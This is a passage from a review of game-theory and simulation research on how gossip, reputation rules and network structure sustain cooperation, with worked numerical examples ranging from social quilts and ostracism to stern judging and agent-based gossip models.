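Ada's other partners must also be willing to carry out the threat to drop her. Jackson, Rodriguez-Barraquer and Tan (2012) studied networks in which people occasionally get a chance to do a contact a favour. Everyone sees whether they do it, and a refusal ends that tie for good. Suppose the favour is so burdensome that people will do it only if refusing would lose them at least m ties. In the running example, with four partners and δ = 0.5, m is 2.

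If everybody dropped anyone who refused a favour, m ties each would be enough to deter cheating. But a cheater's other partners may want to forgive her. Suppose Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan all know one another, m is 2, and Ada refuses Ben. Those two lose their tie, but all four can still exchange favours around the ring Ada–Cleo–Ben–Dan, where everyone has two ties to lose. If they settle for that, Ada loses one tie instead of three, and refusing was worth it. This group of four is therefore less able to enforce favours than a triangle.

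A ring of four on its own passes this test. If Ada refuses Ben a favour, her only remaining tie is to Dan, which is not enough to make her do favours for him. That tie therefore fails too, followed by Dan's tie to Cleo and then Cleo's to Ben. Ada's refusal ends both of her ties, but it also ends everyone else's.

Jackson and his co-authors therefore added the requirement that a refusal may damage only the two people involved and the contacts they share. The networks that meet both requirements are "social quilts", patchworks of small cliques in which each member has m ties to lose. When m is 2, the cliques are triangles. If Ada belongs to one triangle with Ben and Cleo and another with Dan and Eve, refusing Ben destroys the first triangle, including the tie between Ben and Cleo, who did nothing wrong, but leaves the second intact. Every tie in a quilt has support, and Jackson and his co-authors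 found that most ties in a sample of Indian villages do as well. Their model assumes that a broken tie can never be repaired, and Wolitzky notes that later work without this assumption allows many more networks.

Cheaters may also buy off their other partners. In a lending model by Karlan and colleagues that Wolitzky reviews, Ada borrows 3 from Ben, whom she barely knows. Cleo's friendship with Ada is worth 5 to each of them, and her friendship with Ben is worth 2 to each. Ada values Cleo's friendship more than the money she borrowed. But she can keep the 3, pay Cleo 2 to make up for the loss of Ben's friendship, and stay friends with Cleo while gaining 1. Ben should therefore lend no more than 2, the value of the weaker of the two friendships that connect him to Ada.

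### Why would a victim keep quiet?

In the cases discussed so far, victims always report what happened to them. According to *Giving Gossips Their Due*, Kandori also showed that almost any mutually beneficial outcome is possible among people who rarely meet, provided they share their information voluntarily. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, asked whether people would want to share it.

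Their starting point is that ostracism leaves innocent people with fewer partners, and therefore with less to lose. Suppose that five people all know one another and everyone immediately hears everything. While all five cooperate, the required δ is 1/3. After the others permanently exclude one cheater, each of them has three partners left and finds a willing one in only three periods out of four, so the required δ rises to 0.4. It rises to 0.5 after two exclusions and to 2/3 after three, the same as with no gossip. At δ = 0.45, cooperation could survive one cheater but not two.

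If the stakes are fixed, a rule that innocent people always keep cooperating can therefore never do better than each pair enforcing its own cooperation. Ali and Miller let partners adjust how much they do for each other, so that the last two innocent people can keep cooperating at a lower level. In their example with three players, a player who makes an effort of a loses a² and gives the partner a + a². If both make that effort, each gains a, and a player who shirks instead gains a² more. Partners meet at random times, and nobody else sees when they meet or what they do. Suppose meetings are frequent enough that all future meetings with one partner are together worth as much as one meeting today.

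When the agreed effort is a, Ada saves a² by shirking. If only the victim punishes her, she loses a, so the highest effort the pair can sustain is 1. If the third player, Cleo, always found out, Ada would lose 2a and the highest effort would be 2. If Cleo finds out only when Ben next meets her and tells her, Ada may get to Cleo first and cheat her as well, which lowers the maximum to 1.25. This is still higher than 1, but it depends on Ben telling Cleo.

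But Ben has a reason to keep quiet. Suppose he meets Cleo, who evidently hasn't heard about Ada. If he tells her, the two of them exclude Ada and fall back to an effort of 1, the most that two people can sustain. He then gets 1 today and 1 in the future, for a total of 2. If he says nothing, Cleo makes an effort of 1.25, and he can cheat her by shirking, which gives him 1.25 + 1.25² ≈ 2.8. The temptation to do this disappears only if the normal effort is no higher than 1, which the pair could have sustained without gossip.

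Ali and Miller proved that this holds generally. When players permanently ostracise cheaters, nobody earns more than they would if each pair enforced its own cooperation. Their proof uses the case of a player whose partners have all cheated except one. That player has only one relationship left to protect, so if the last partner still expects more effort than that relationship alone can sustain, the player does better by hiding the past and shirking. In the same way, excluding Ada removes one of Ben's own reasons to cooperate, even though he is willing to punish her.

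The result depends on the model's assumption that people can conceal a meeting, though they can't invent one. If everyone could see when meetings took place, people who failed to report one would seem to have something to hide, so they would have to disclose everything and permanent ostracism would work. The result also depends on both sides of a trade being able to gain by cheating. *Communication and Cooperation in Markets* (Ali and Miller, 2022) finds that when only one side can, the need for honest reports does not limit how much people can trade. A customer who pays in advance has no way to cheat the next seller, so has nothing to gain by hiding what the last one did.

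### Forgiveness and restitution

If Ben expects Ada to come back, he has more to lose by cheating Cleo, because he might still be an outcast when Ada returns. In Ali and Miller's version, each cheater is forgiven at a random time, independently of the others. This temporary ostracism does strictly better than permanent ostracism if r < 2λ(n − 3), where n is the number of players, r the rate at which they discount the future and λ the rate at which each pair meets. When r equals λ, as in the example above, four players are enough. The separate timing is essential, because if everyone were forgiven at the same moment, Ben could cheat Cleo and be readmitted along with Ada, and temporary ostracism would lose its advantage.

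In *Seeking Relationship Support*, Miller and Tan (2021) replace exclusion with restitution. After Ada cheats Ben, she has to act first whenever they meet and make a large effort, while he does just enough in return to leave her with no gain. Ben earns exactly what he would have earned if she had never cheated him. He has as much to lose as before, so he has no reason to deceive Cleo, and he and Cleo keep cooperating at the same level. Ada's other partners eventually demand the same from her if they can hear about the cheating through contacts they share with her.

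After cheating Ben, Ada may still try to slow the spread of the news. Suppose she meets Cleo, who also knows many of her other partners. Cheating Cleo would set off a wave of warnings, so Ada may do better to treat her honestly and cheat the others first. Miller and Tan show that cheating Ben is still a mistake, because Ben will tell Cleo, Cleo will tell the rest, and the news spreads fast enough by this route alone to deter Ada.

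With these strategies, every tie that has support can reach the highest effort that a stable routine can sustain in an isolated triangle, while ties without support stay at the level two people can sustain alone. Players need to know only their own contacts and which of them know each other. One mutual friend is enough to raise a tie to the higher level, and in these strategies a second adds nothing, so nobody has a reason to seek one. This may explain why real social networks have so few triangles compared with the cliques that are optimal in many theories.

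Miller and Tan built this into a model of a growing network. Newcomers first meet strangers, then friends of those strangers, and form a tie if its cost is low enough. They then reconsider the ties they turned down, counting the support those ties would bring to relationships they already have. As newcomers meet more people, average clustering falls towards zero, while the share of ties with support approaches a positive limit. Support can persist as clustering falls because each tie needs only one shared friend. If Ada has ten contacts who form five pairs of friends, all her ties have support, but only five of the 45 possible pairs know each other, so her χ is 0.11. With a hundred contacts in fifty pairs, her χ would be 0.01, but she would still lose two partners for every one she cheated.

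## What happens when gossip is false or people disagree?

Cleo, a friend of both Ben and Ada, protects Ben only if she believes his account of what Ada did and judges it as he does. Most of the models so far assume both. But Cleo may mishear Ben, Ben may lie, or Cleo may think Ada was right to refuse him.

### Four ways to judge a refusal

*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) compares four well-known assessment rules. Under all four, donors get a good reputation for giving to someone with a good reputation and a bad one for refusing. The rules differ in the reputation they assign for giving to or refusing someone with a bad reputation. The table gives the donor's new reputation.

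| Assessment rule | Gives to a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Gives to a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Suppose everybody knows that Ada is a cheater. Ben meets her and refuses to give while Cleo watches. Image scoring counts every refusal as bad, even the refusal of a cheater, so Cleo now thinks badly of Ben and refuses him at their next meeting. Ben saved 1 by refusing Ada but lost the 3 that Cleo would have given him. He would have done better to give to Ada, and so would everyone else who meets her. If they all realize this, nobody refuses Ada and she loses nothing by cheating.

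Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, put the problem as two conditions. Let G be the amount by which giving, compared with refusing, raises a donor's chance of a good reputation when the recipient is good, and B the same amount when the recipient is bad. People will give to the good and refuse the bad only if

G × b > c and B × b < c.

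The stake is b because a player is a recipient once, on average, before acting again and earning a new reputation. Under image scoring, G and B are both 1, so b would have to be both larger and smaller than c. Under simple standing, G is 1 and B is 0. Under stern judging, B is −1 because giving to a bad person gives the donor a bad reputation.

Shunning also meets both conditions, but it works badly because anyone who meets a bad person gets a bad reputation, whatever they do. Occasional misjudgments reduce the number of good reputations, and only misjudgments in the other direction increase it. If the two kinds of mistake are equally likely, half the population ends up with a bad reputation, however rare the mistakes are, and only half of all meetings end in a gift.

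Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically through a larger set of rules, in which the donor's own previous reputation can matter too. They found eight that sustain nearly full cooperation and resist invasion by any rare alternative. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, describe what these "leading eight" have in common:

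- Good donors give to good recipients and stay good.
- Donors who refuse a good recipient become bad.
- Good donors may refuse a bad recipient and stay good.
- Bad donors become good again by giving to a good recipient.

Image scoring and shunning fail because they give a bad reputation to people who refuse to help a cheater. Simple standing and stern judging are among the leading eight norms. These norms differ in whether a good donor who gives to a bad recipient stays good, and in how observers judge a bad donor who meets a bad recipient. There are two options in the first case and four in the second, which gives eight norms.

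Earlier proofs about such rules assumed that mistakes almost never happen. Glynatsi and colleagues dropped that assumption. They calculated how much more a player with a good reputation can expect to earn than one with a bad reputation, then checked whether obeying the rule is a player's best choice in every situation. If observers misjudge an action with probability u, simple standing and stern judging sustain cooperation when (1 − 2u)b > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation survives as long as observers misjudge less than a third of the actions they see.

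The effect of missing information depends on which information is missing. Kim and Murase find that nothing changes if observers miss some of a donor's actions and keep their old opinion. Each action is less likely to count, but a reputation lasts proportionally longer, and the two effects cancel. By contrast, if the recipient's reputation is sometimes unavailable when a donor needs it, donors must give to strangers, so cheaters receive help whenever donors don't know their reputation. If donors know the recipient's reputation with probability q, cooperation requires qb > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, they must know it in more than one meeting in three.

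All of this assumes public reputations, as theorists still do. For example, *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Colnaghi, 2026) uses the public model as the cleanest setting and leaves private opinions as an extension.

### When the witness disagrees

Suppose Ada cheated Ben and Cleo has not heard about it. When Ben refuses to cooperate with Ada, Cleo thinks he has refused someone in good standing. All four rules condemn that, so she refuses to cooperate with him in turn. Distrust can then spread among people who have only followed the rule, as it could in David-Barrett's model if a single warning were enough.

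Disagreement disrupts stern judging most. If nobody makes mistakes, an observer approves of a donor exactly when the two of them agree about the recipient. If both think well of the recipient, the donor gives and the observer approves. If both think badly of the recipient, the donor refuses and the observer still approves. If they disagree, the observer condemns the donor. Suppose that 90% of all opinions are good and that people form them independently of one another. Two people then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so after everyone has judged everyone again, 82% of opinions are good. Over the next three rounds the share falls to 70%, 58% and 51%, by which point reputations are almost random.

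Once opinions are random, with good and bad equally likely, a player's conduct has no effect on them. If a donor gives, the half of observers who like the recipient approve, and if the donor refuses, the other half approve. Over one turn as recipient and one as donor, a player who always defects expects to receive 1.5 and spends nothing. A player who gives only to people she thinks good also expects 1.5 but spends 0.5 on average, and a player who gives to everyone spends 1. Defectors therefore do best, and raising the benefit b does not help cooperators because everybody receives the same amount.

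Murase and Hilbe proved that when people's opinions are statistically independent, no rule that sustains cooperation is evolutionarily stable. Ben's opinion of Ada tells him nothing about Cleo's, so he cannot improve his standing with Cleo by treating Ada according to what he thinks of her. He does best either to give to everyone or to give to no one, depending on whether giving benefits him on average. The proof covers only populations in which everyone follows one rule. Some models of simple standing suggest that a mixture of people who discriminate and people who always give might still hold off cheaters, but nobody knows whether such a mixture would survive against every other strategy.

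Cooperation can fail even when everyone watches everything. Murase and Hilbe consider a population in which all members see each action but occasionally misjudge it, each independently. Under stern judging, these small disagreements multiply until opinions are again no better than coin tosses, and cooperation fails however large b is. Simple standing holds up better, because observers never condemn anyone for how they treat a person the observer thinks is bad. Even so, if Ben thinks badly of Ada, the chance that Cleo thinks well of her is about one half when mistakes are rare. Refusing Ada then loses Ben 3 with probability 1/2, an expected loss of 1.5, while giving to her loses him only 1, so he does better by giving. Simple standing is stable here only if b is between one and two times c, so larger benefits from cooperation make it harder to punish cheaters.

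Whether Ben gives therefore depends on how often people agree. Let a be the probability that Cleo thinks well of a recipient, given that Ben does. Under stern judging, giving to that recipient earns Cleo's approval with probability a, and refusing earns it with probability 1 − a. Ben gives only if (2a − 1)(1 − 2u)b > c. With b = 3, c = 1 and u = 0.02, a must exceed about 0.67.

### How much gossip creates enough agreement?

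People who talk about Ada tend to end up with the same opinion of her. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, worked out how much talking this takes. Their players follow one of three strategies: always give, never give, or give only to recipients they consider good. Everyone plays the donation game with everyone else. Each observer then judges each donor by one randomly chosen game, so Ben may judge Ada by how she treated Cleo, while Eve judges Ada by how she treated Dan. Observers misjudge an action with probability u_a, and donors who mean to give fail to do so with probability u_e.

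Then the gossip begins. In each round, every player picks a random peer and adopts that peer's opinion of Ada. Two players who happen to pick the same peer now agree, which happens with probability 1/N in a population of N. Otherwise they are as likely to disagree as any two players were before. Each round therefore leaves a share 1 − 1/N of the disagreement, and T rounds leave about e^(−T/N). Writing τ for T/N,

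disagreement after gossip = disagreement before gossip × e^(−τ).

The same happens for every other player. Observation and gossip alternate until reputations settle, and players copy the strategies that earn more only after that.

Without gossip, stern judging always leads to a population of defectors. With gossip, a population of discriminating players is stable if two conditions hold. Write v for b/c. The benefit must be large enough to sustain cooperation under public reputations:

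v > v\* = 1 / ((1 − 2u_a)(1 − u_e)).

And the gossip must last long enough:

τ > τ\* = ln[ (2 − v / (v − 1/(2(1 − u_a)))) × v / (v − v\*) ].

With v = 5 and both error rates at 0.02, v\* = 1/(0.96 × 0.98) ≈ 1.06. The first factor in the logarithm is 2 − 5/4.49 ≈ 0.886, and the second is 5/3.94 ≈ 1.27. Their product is 1.126, and its logarithm gives τ\* ≈ 0.12.

| b/c | Critical τ\* | Rounds of gossip among 100 people | Good opinions at the threshold |
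|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.51 | 51 | 76% |
| 2 | 0.34 | 34 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.21 | 21 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.12 | 12 | 56% |

A critical value of 0.12 represents a lot of gossip, because τ is the number of rounds of gossip divided by the population size. Among 100 people, everybody adopts somebody else's opinion of Ada twelve times between one observation of her and the next, and does the same for each of the other 98 people. Among 10,000 people, the number is about 1,200. Kawakatsu and colleagues point out that in an infinite population, no finite amount of this gossip would change the level of agreement. People would probably agree sooner if they compared several opinions before settling on one, instead of copying a random peer.

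Crossing the threshold makes cooperation stable but not universal. At b/c = 3, only 60% of opinions are good at that point (last column), so about four meetings in ten still end without a gift. The share rises to 90% at τ = 1 and to 96% with unlimited gossip. Gossip also does not start cooperation, because a population of defectors is stable too. The outcome therefore depends on how many discriminating players there are at the start.

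Far less gossip is needed when it comes from a common source than when it passes between peers. Suppose each person consults the same individual with probability Q and otherwise keeps their own view. Two people both adopt the source's opinion with probability Q², so disagreement shrinks by the factor 1 − Q². This is equivalent to peer-to-peer gossip with τ = −ln(1 − Q²). Whatever the size of the population, Q = 0.33 is enough to sustain cooperation at b/c = 5, and Q = 0.43 is enough at b/c = 3.

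Everyone in this population plays everyone else and can gossip with anyone, so opinions about Ada always drift towards agreement. On a real network, people talk mainly to their own contacts, and each neighbourhood could settle on its own opinion of her. Kawakatsu and colleagues leave open when a population would split this way.

### Mistakes, slander and lies

Gossip can also become less accurate as people repeat it, because small errors add up. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, each retelling has a 1% chance of turning a good opinion into a bad one, or a bad one into a good one. If 90% of the group thought well of someone at first, on average only 68% would after 40 rounds. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that such noise raises the amount of gossip needed to sustain cooperation. It also raises the minimum benefit at which cooperation can last, and more gossip cannot make up for that.

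Errors that lean in one direction can do less damage, and sometimes none. If gossips tend to turn bad reports into good ones, cooperation under stern judging needs less gossip. A slight lean towards slander means it needs more. But when noise is considerable, a strong lean towards slander also helps, and cooperation may then need less gossip than if everyone repeated the news correctly. This is because stern judging depends more on agreement than on truth. If everyone agrees that Ada is bad, even wrongly, they also agree that Ben was right to refuse to help her, and Ada can recover her reputation the next time somebody judges her. Under simple standing and shunning, the more gossips lean towards slander, the more gossip it takes to keep out defectors.

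These errors affect everybody alike, whereas a liar chooses whom to lie about. Ada can cheat Ben and then tell Cleo that Ben cheated her. If Ben also reports Ada and Cleo has no other source, the two reports cancel out. Ben may also keep quiet for strategic reasons, as in Ali and Miller's model. Kawakatsu and colleagues cite work in which habitual liars sometimes did better than honest gossips, although their lies tended to undermine cooperation. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* (2022) draws the conclusion in its title from a simulation.

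Cross-checking and the risk of being found out may both limit lying. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* (2021) describes gossip as an easy way to punish people who take without giving, but a risky one, because the target may find out who talked. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* (2021) examines cross-checking alongside social bonding. If three people are each wrong about Ada 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority of them is wrong only 2.8% of the time. The calculation fails if all three heard the story from Ben, which is quite likely in a tight circle of friends. The triangles that bring a warning to Cleo quickly can therefore also make one person's lie look like three independent reports.

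### What does the gossip get out of it?

Americans who let researchers record samples of their conversations spent an average of 52 minutes a day talking about people who were not there (Gilson 2024, *Psst — Wanna Know Why Gossip Has Evolved in Every Human Society?*). When Ben warns Cleo about Ada, he spends the time and Cleo gets the benefit. In an evolutionary model, someone who listens but never tells would save that effort and do better than Ben, so gossip would die out.

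Pan, Hsiao and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the evolution of gossip*, argue that people gossip because others behave better towards someone who might gossip about them. Their simulated agents each decide whether to gossip and which of six strategies to use in a game where a cooperator loses 1 and the partner gains 3. Two strategies always cooperate or always defect, whoever the partner is. "Virtuous" agents cooperate if they expect their partner to. "Exploitive" agents cooperate only with partners they believe they can't easily take advantage of. "Opportunists" cooperate with gossips, who could damage their reputation, and defect against everyone else. "Reverse opportunists" do the opposite.

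Stanford CDDRL's *Simulating Gossip as a Means of Conveying Information and Boosting Cooperation* reports that 90% of the agents eventually gossiped and 78% cooperated. Exploitive agents made up 57% of the population and opportunists 18%. With that many opportunists, a gossiper whom they recognise collects about 0.18 × 3 = 0.54 more per meeting than an agent who doesn't gossip. Opportunists thus reward the gossip that spreads everyone's reputation. When Pan and colleagues removed this effect, so that gossip informed listeners but did not make anyone treat the gossiper better, gossiping did not spread.

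The result depends on partners knowing who gossips. It also means that most of the cooperation comes from agents who would cheat if they thought they could get away with it. Pan and colleagues show only that gossip could have evolved this way.

### When disagreement settles into camps

People can agree within their own group but disagree with other groups. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) models a population divided into two equal groups, each of which shares its own opinion of every person. Under stern judging, Ben keeps his good reputation in his own group when he refuses to help someone he considers bad, because his group considers that person bad too. The other group judges him by its own opinions. Once mistakes have accumulated, the two groups agree about a given person only about half the time, so each thinks well of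 about half the other's members. People then give to nearly everyone in their own group and to roughly half of the other, although no strategy in the model takes group membership into account.

In the same study, people could judge a whole group by the conduct of one random member, a crude stereotype. When these stereotypes were more widely shared than individual reputations, they led to more cooperation, so agreement mattered more than accuracy.

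Groups can also form where none existed. *Dynamical Models Explaining Social Balance and Evolution of Cooperation* (Traag, Van Dooren and De Leenheer, 2013) compares two ways Ben might revise his opinion of Ada. He can ask everyone else what they think of her, giving more weight to people he likes, or he can talk to Ada about everyone else and like her more if they agree. Suppose Ben likes Cleo, Cleo likes Ada, and Ada dislikes Cleo. Ben will like Ada more if he asks Cleo about her, but less if he talks to Ada about Cleo.

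In the simulations, agents cooperate with those they like and defect against those they dislike, so Ada, who dislikes Cleo, cheats her even though Cleo treats Ada well. Ben can learn how Ada behaves by asking her about Cleo, whereas asking Cleo about Ada tells him only whom Cleo favours. Agents who asked others about a person could not beat defectors at any benefit below 20 times the cost. Agents who compared views with the person did well against defectors at much lower benefits, but their opinions almost always split the population into two factions whose members cooperated with each other and defected against the other faction. The model also requires Ada to be candid about whom she dislikes, and a real cheater would hardly tell Ben that she plans to cheat his friend.

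Gross and De Dreu (2019), in *The rise and fall of cooperation through reputation and group polarization*, traced such factions to the way people use the opinions of their enemies. Their agents consult everyone before deciding whether to cooperate. "Friend-focused" agents count only their friends' opinions, so they favour a friend's friend and avoid a friend's enemy. "Heider" agents, named after the psychologist Fritz Heider, also favour an enemy's enemy and avoid an enemy's friend. Populations of Heider agents split into two opposing groups in 93% of runs and formed a single group in the rest. Friend-focused agents formed many small circles that did not cooperate with one another.

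Each type has a weakness. Suppose Eve cheats everyone, so Ben and Cleo both dislike her, and Ada happens to be on bad terms with Ben and Cleo. If Ada is a Heider agent, she counts Eve as a friend because her enemies dislike Eve, and Eve exploits her. A friend-focused Ada would ignore what Ben and Cleo think. When Gross and De Dreu let strategies compete, Heider agents alone died out against defectors, while friend-focused agents alone survived with little cooperation. When both types were present, the population cycled. Friend-focused agents built small circles, a few Heider agents joined these into larger groups, Heider agents became numerous, defectors invaded, and cooperation collapsed until new small circles formed. With more memory for other people's opinions, agents built more cooperative ties, but the cycles also sped up, from 6 per thousand generations with low memory to 24 with high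 memory.

Ben's own experience can correct what he hears. Gossip carried great weight in this first model. Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2024) varied that weight in *Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations*. They set the probability that an agent cooperates when its own experience of a partner is good but the gossip is bad, and the probability that it cooperates when its experience is bad but the gossip is good.

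| When experience and gossip conflict | Agents who listen only to friends | Agents who also use enemies' opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly follow gossip | Few cooperative ties, defectors kept out | Two hostile groups, defectors win |
| Mostly follow experience | Small circles, defectors kept out | Less division, defectors kept out |
| Usually cooperate if either is favourable | Large-scale, stable cooperation | Two hostile groups, defectors win |

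The trusting agents who listened only to friends did best. They usually cooperated after a single good sign, but Eve gives Ada none. She has cheated Ada's friends, so none of them recommends her, and once she has cheated Ada, Ada's own experience is bad too. An honest stranger needs only one of Ada's friends to recommend him, and an honest partner with a bad reputation can keep Ada's trust by treating her well. This kind of trust repairs mistaken reputations without protecting cheaters, provided that Ada ignores advice from people who have cheated her.

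## Which network features help, and which hurt?

People can use gossip only if it reaches them in time. When Ada cheats Ben, their mutual friends can use his warning immediately and check it against their own experience. But ties between people who already know the story don't spread it to anyone new.

### Checking against reach

Suppose that everyone has k ties and the same clustering coefficient χ. Each of Ben's k contacts has k − 1 ties besides the one to him. On average a share χ of these lead to his other contacts, and the rest lead to people he does not know. Within two steps, his story can therefore reach at most

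k(1 + (k − 1)(1 − χ))

people. With k = 4, this is 16 people at χ = 0 and 7.6 at χ = 0.7. The figure is a maximum because two of his contacts may know the same outsider. In the most clustered of David-Barrett's 59 ten-player networks, the actual average is 6.8. In return, Ben has more contacts in common with Ada, on average χ(k − 1), which is none at χ = 0 and 2.1 at χ = 0.7.

The difference in reach grows with every retelling. Suppose 1,000 people have four ties each and all repeat the story to everyone they know. If χ is 0, the story can reach up to 160 people in four steps and 484 in five. If they instead live in groups of five like those in the most clustered network, each group has only two ties to the outside, so the 200 groups form a ring. The story then moves one group further in each direction every three steps and needs about 100 steps to reach a third of the population.

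| Four ties each | χ = 0 | χ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts that victim and cheater share, on average | 0 | 2.1 |
| People within two steps of the victim, at most | 16 | 7.6 |
| Steps to reach a third of 1,000 people | 5 at best | about 100 |

Which column is better depends on whom Ada meets next. If she always deals with the same four people, only those four need to hear the story. If she moves on after each betrayal to a random stranger among the thousand, it hardly matters whether Ben's friends know one another. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation among strangers requires donors to know the recipient's reputation in more than one meeting in three, so the story has to reach about a third of the population. In the clustered network, Ada could spend a long time dealing with people in groups the story hasn't reached.

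### Clustering among people who keep their partners

In *Evolutionary Reputation Games On Social Networks* (2007), Avin and Dayan-Rosenman simulated a reputation game on networks with short average path lengths and different amounts of clustering. As they expected, more clustering promoted cooperation, but the population took longer to settle on it. They describe this as a trade-off between speed and mental effort. Players who remember more, or keep track of more people, can reach cooperation quickly in a less clustered network, while players with poorer memories need the clustering and reach cooperation more slowly. They connect this with the observation that real groups that enforce norms without formal institutions tend to be highly clustered, while groups whose members change quickly tend not to be. Members of a high-turnover group might leave before the group had time to settle on cooperation.

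In Neumann's (2020) *Indirect Reciprocity with Contagious Reputation in Large-Scale Small-World Networks*, the gossip itself travels along ties. The players start on a ring, where each knows her nearest neighbours, and the model redirects each tie to a random player with probability p. In every round, each player can pay 1 to give 2 to a random contact. The recipient always updates her opinion of the donor. Each of her contacts hears what the donor did with probability 1/2, and each contact of those who heard then hears with probability 1/4. The twelve strategies range from always giving to never giving, and the ones in between require a more or less favourable opinion of the recipient. After ten rounds a new generation takes over, with more players using the strategies that earned more.

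With 300 players, generous strategies persisted when a tenth of the ties were redirected (p = 0.1) but died out one after another at about p = 0.2. Redirecting a fifth of the ties destroys about half of the triangles, since a triangle survives only if all three of its ties do (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). At p = 0.05, generous strategies lasted even among 20,000 players.

But strategies persist easily in this simulation. Neumann passes each strategy's average earnings through an S-shaped function before calculating its share of the next generation. An average of 5 becomes 0.993 and an average of 10 becomes 0.99995, so strategies with those averages end up almost equally common. The share also doesn't depend on how many players used the strategy before, so a small advantage never builds up. When every strategy earns a clearly positive amount, each of the twelve gets about a twelfth of the population, or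 8.3%. In the run with 20,000 players, those who always gave made up about 8.1% and those who never gave about 8.4%. Clustering therefore kept generous players from being ruined, but the simulation gives no evidence that it let them earn more than cheaters.

Righi and Takács, whose 2018 comparison favoured information from closed triads, also had players who rely on such information compete with players who don't. They placed 240 players on a random network in which any two had a tie with probability 0.1, so each had about 24 contacts. Before an interaction, a "connected" player looked at how the partner had last treated a randomly chosen contact the two shared. An "unconnected" player looked at how the partner had treated any of the partner's contacts. Players occasionally copied the contact who earned most. Connected players usually prevailed, even when unconnected players outnumbered them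 at the start.

Righi and Takács explain this by who can retaliate. If Ben refuses Ada because she cheated Cleo, and all three play one another, his refusal affects all of them within a step or two. If the information comes from somebody Ben will never meet, he and that person cannot help each other.

People can share contacts even in a network with little clustering. In a random network like theirs, with tie probability 0.1, χ is only about 0.1. Yet two people with a tie have on average 238 × 0.01, or about 2.4, contacts in common, and only about 9% of ties have no shared contact. With about 24 ties each, people can have both common friends and wide reach. Having both is hardest when people have few ties.

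### Gossip among changing partners

Giardini and Vilone (2016), in *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, studied how much gossip a population needs to sustain cooperation when people work in changing groups. The bipartite network has two kinds of nodes, agents and groups, and its ties show who belongs to which group. The agents play a public goods game in which each unit contributed returns 0.85 to every member, including the giver. The giver loses 0.15 per unit, but the group as a whole receives 3.4 if it has four members and 17 if it has twenty. Each group's permanent members fill the remaining places with outsiders whose reputation is, on average, not negative.

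Each agent either always contributes or never does, so gossip can support cooperation only by influencing who is chosen as a member. When all members were permanent, cooperation disappeared. In a population of 200 with half the places permanent, groups of four needed at least five stages of play and gossip for contributors to win, while groups of twenty needed two.

An agent hears about 50 reports per stage on average, and the group chooses its first outsiders before anyone has heard anything. Five stages therefore allow four informed choices and about 200 reports, roughly one for every other person in the population, while two stages allow one informed choice and about 50 reports. Larger groups probably need less gossip because their members see more for themselves. With half the places permanent, an agent belongs to two groups on average and so watches about six others per round in groups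 of four, but about 38 in groups of twenty. Larger groups also produce more for each contributor, so exclusion hurts a defector more. When only agents who thought well of each other exchanged information, cooperation was harder to sustain, since even defectors can pass on useful news about other defectors.

These agents gossip far more freely than people do. Majewski and Giardini, in *Realistic gossip in Trust Game on networks*, cite a finding that only about 1% of the possible combinations of speaker, listener and target occur in real organisations. They built that selectivity into their simulation, in which 16 to 36 agents gossip along real networks of friendship and dislike. Whether an agent passes on a story depends on how it feels about the listener and the target, and on whether the news is good or bad. In the trust game, one agent sends resources to another, who receives three times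 the amount and may return some. Cooperators stop cooperating with partners whose reputation is too low. In the basic version, defectors always cheat.

When everyone knew everyone's average record, cooperators ended up richer than defectors in 43% of runs. With selective local gossip, this fell to 31%, because cooperators could no longer tell who the defectors were. The population as a whole still earned more, because poorly informed cooperators kept trusting strangers and every transfer tripled in value. Compared with full information, cooperators gained about 0.5 units and defectors about 8, so nearly all the extra wealth went to defectors.

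Agents gossip on one network and trade on another, so a warning reaches the next trading partner only by luck, which helps explain why gossip did so little. Majewski and Giardini suggest that cooperation might have done better if the two networks had overlapped, though they add that people in close circles tend to repeat what the others already believe. Simple gossip that ignored friendships and dislikes did about as well as selective gossip, and only full information was clearly better.

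Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, directly varied the reach of gossip among learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. In the first experiment, 15 agents formed random groups of five in each of 1,000 rounds and played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each agent rated those it had observed, then averaged its opinions with those of all agents within a given radius. Agents without reputations learned to defect. Agents with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds, whether the radius was 5, 10 or unlimited. Extra reach may have added little because each agent met every other agent in two of every seven rounds on average, and so soon knew nearly everyone first-hand.

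The reward also makes the result less informative about whether gossip deters defection. Each round, an agent's reward is its payoff plus its own reputation, a number between −1 and 1. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the others do, but moving from the worst reputation to the best adds 2. An agent surrounded by cooperators therefore gains by cooperating even if nobody would ever stop cooperating with it.

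Reach mattered more in Wu's second experiment, a game called Harvest. Ten agents collect apples that regrow only if others remain nearby, and they can fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent from play. Without reputations, agents stripped the orchard and earned about 50 each. With reputations, they earned more than 110, even when they shared no opinions.

Wider sharing improved the harvest further and directed more of the beams at agents with bad reputations. It also made earnings less equal. Wu suggests this may be because an agent whom everybody distrusts faces repeated time-outs and has little chance to recover. An early mistake could be just as hard to recover from in a village where everyone hears all the gossip. Sharing opinions only with nearby agents preserved most of the gains without making earnings less equal.

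### How many ties?

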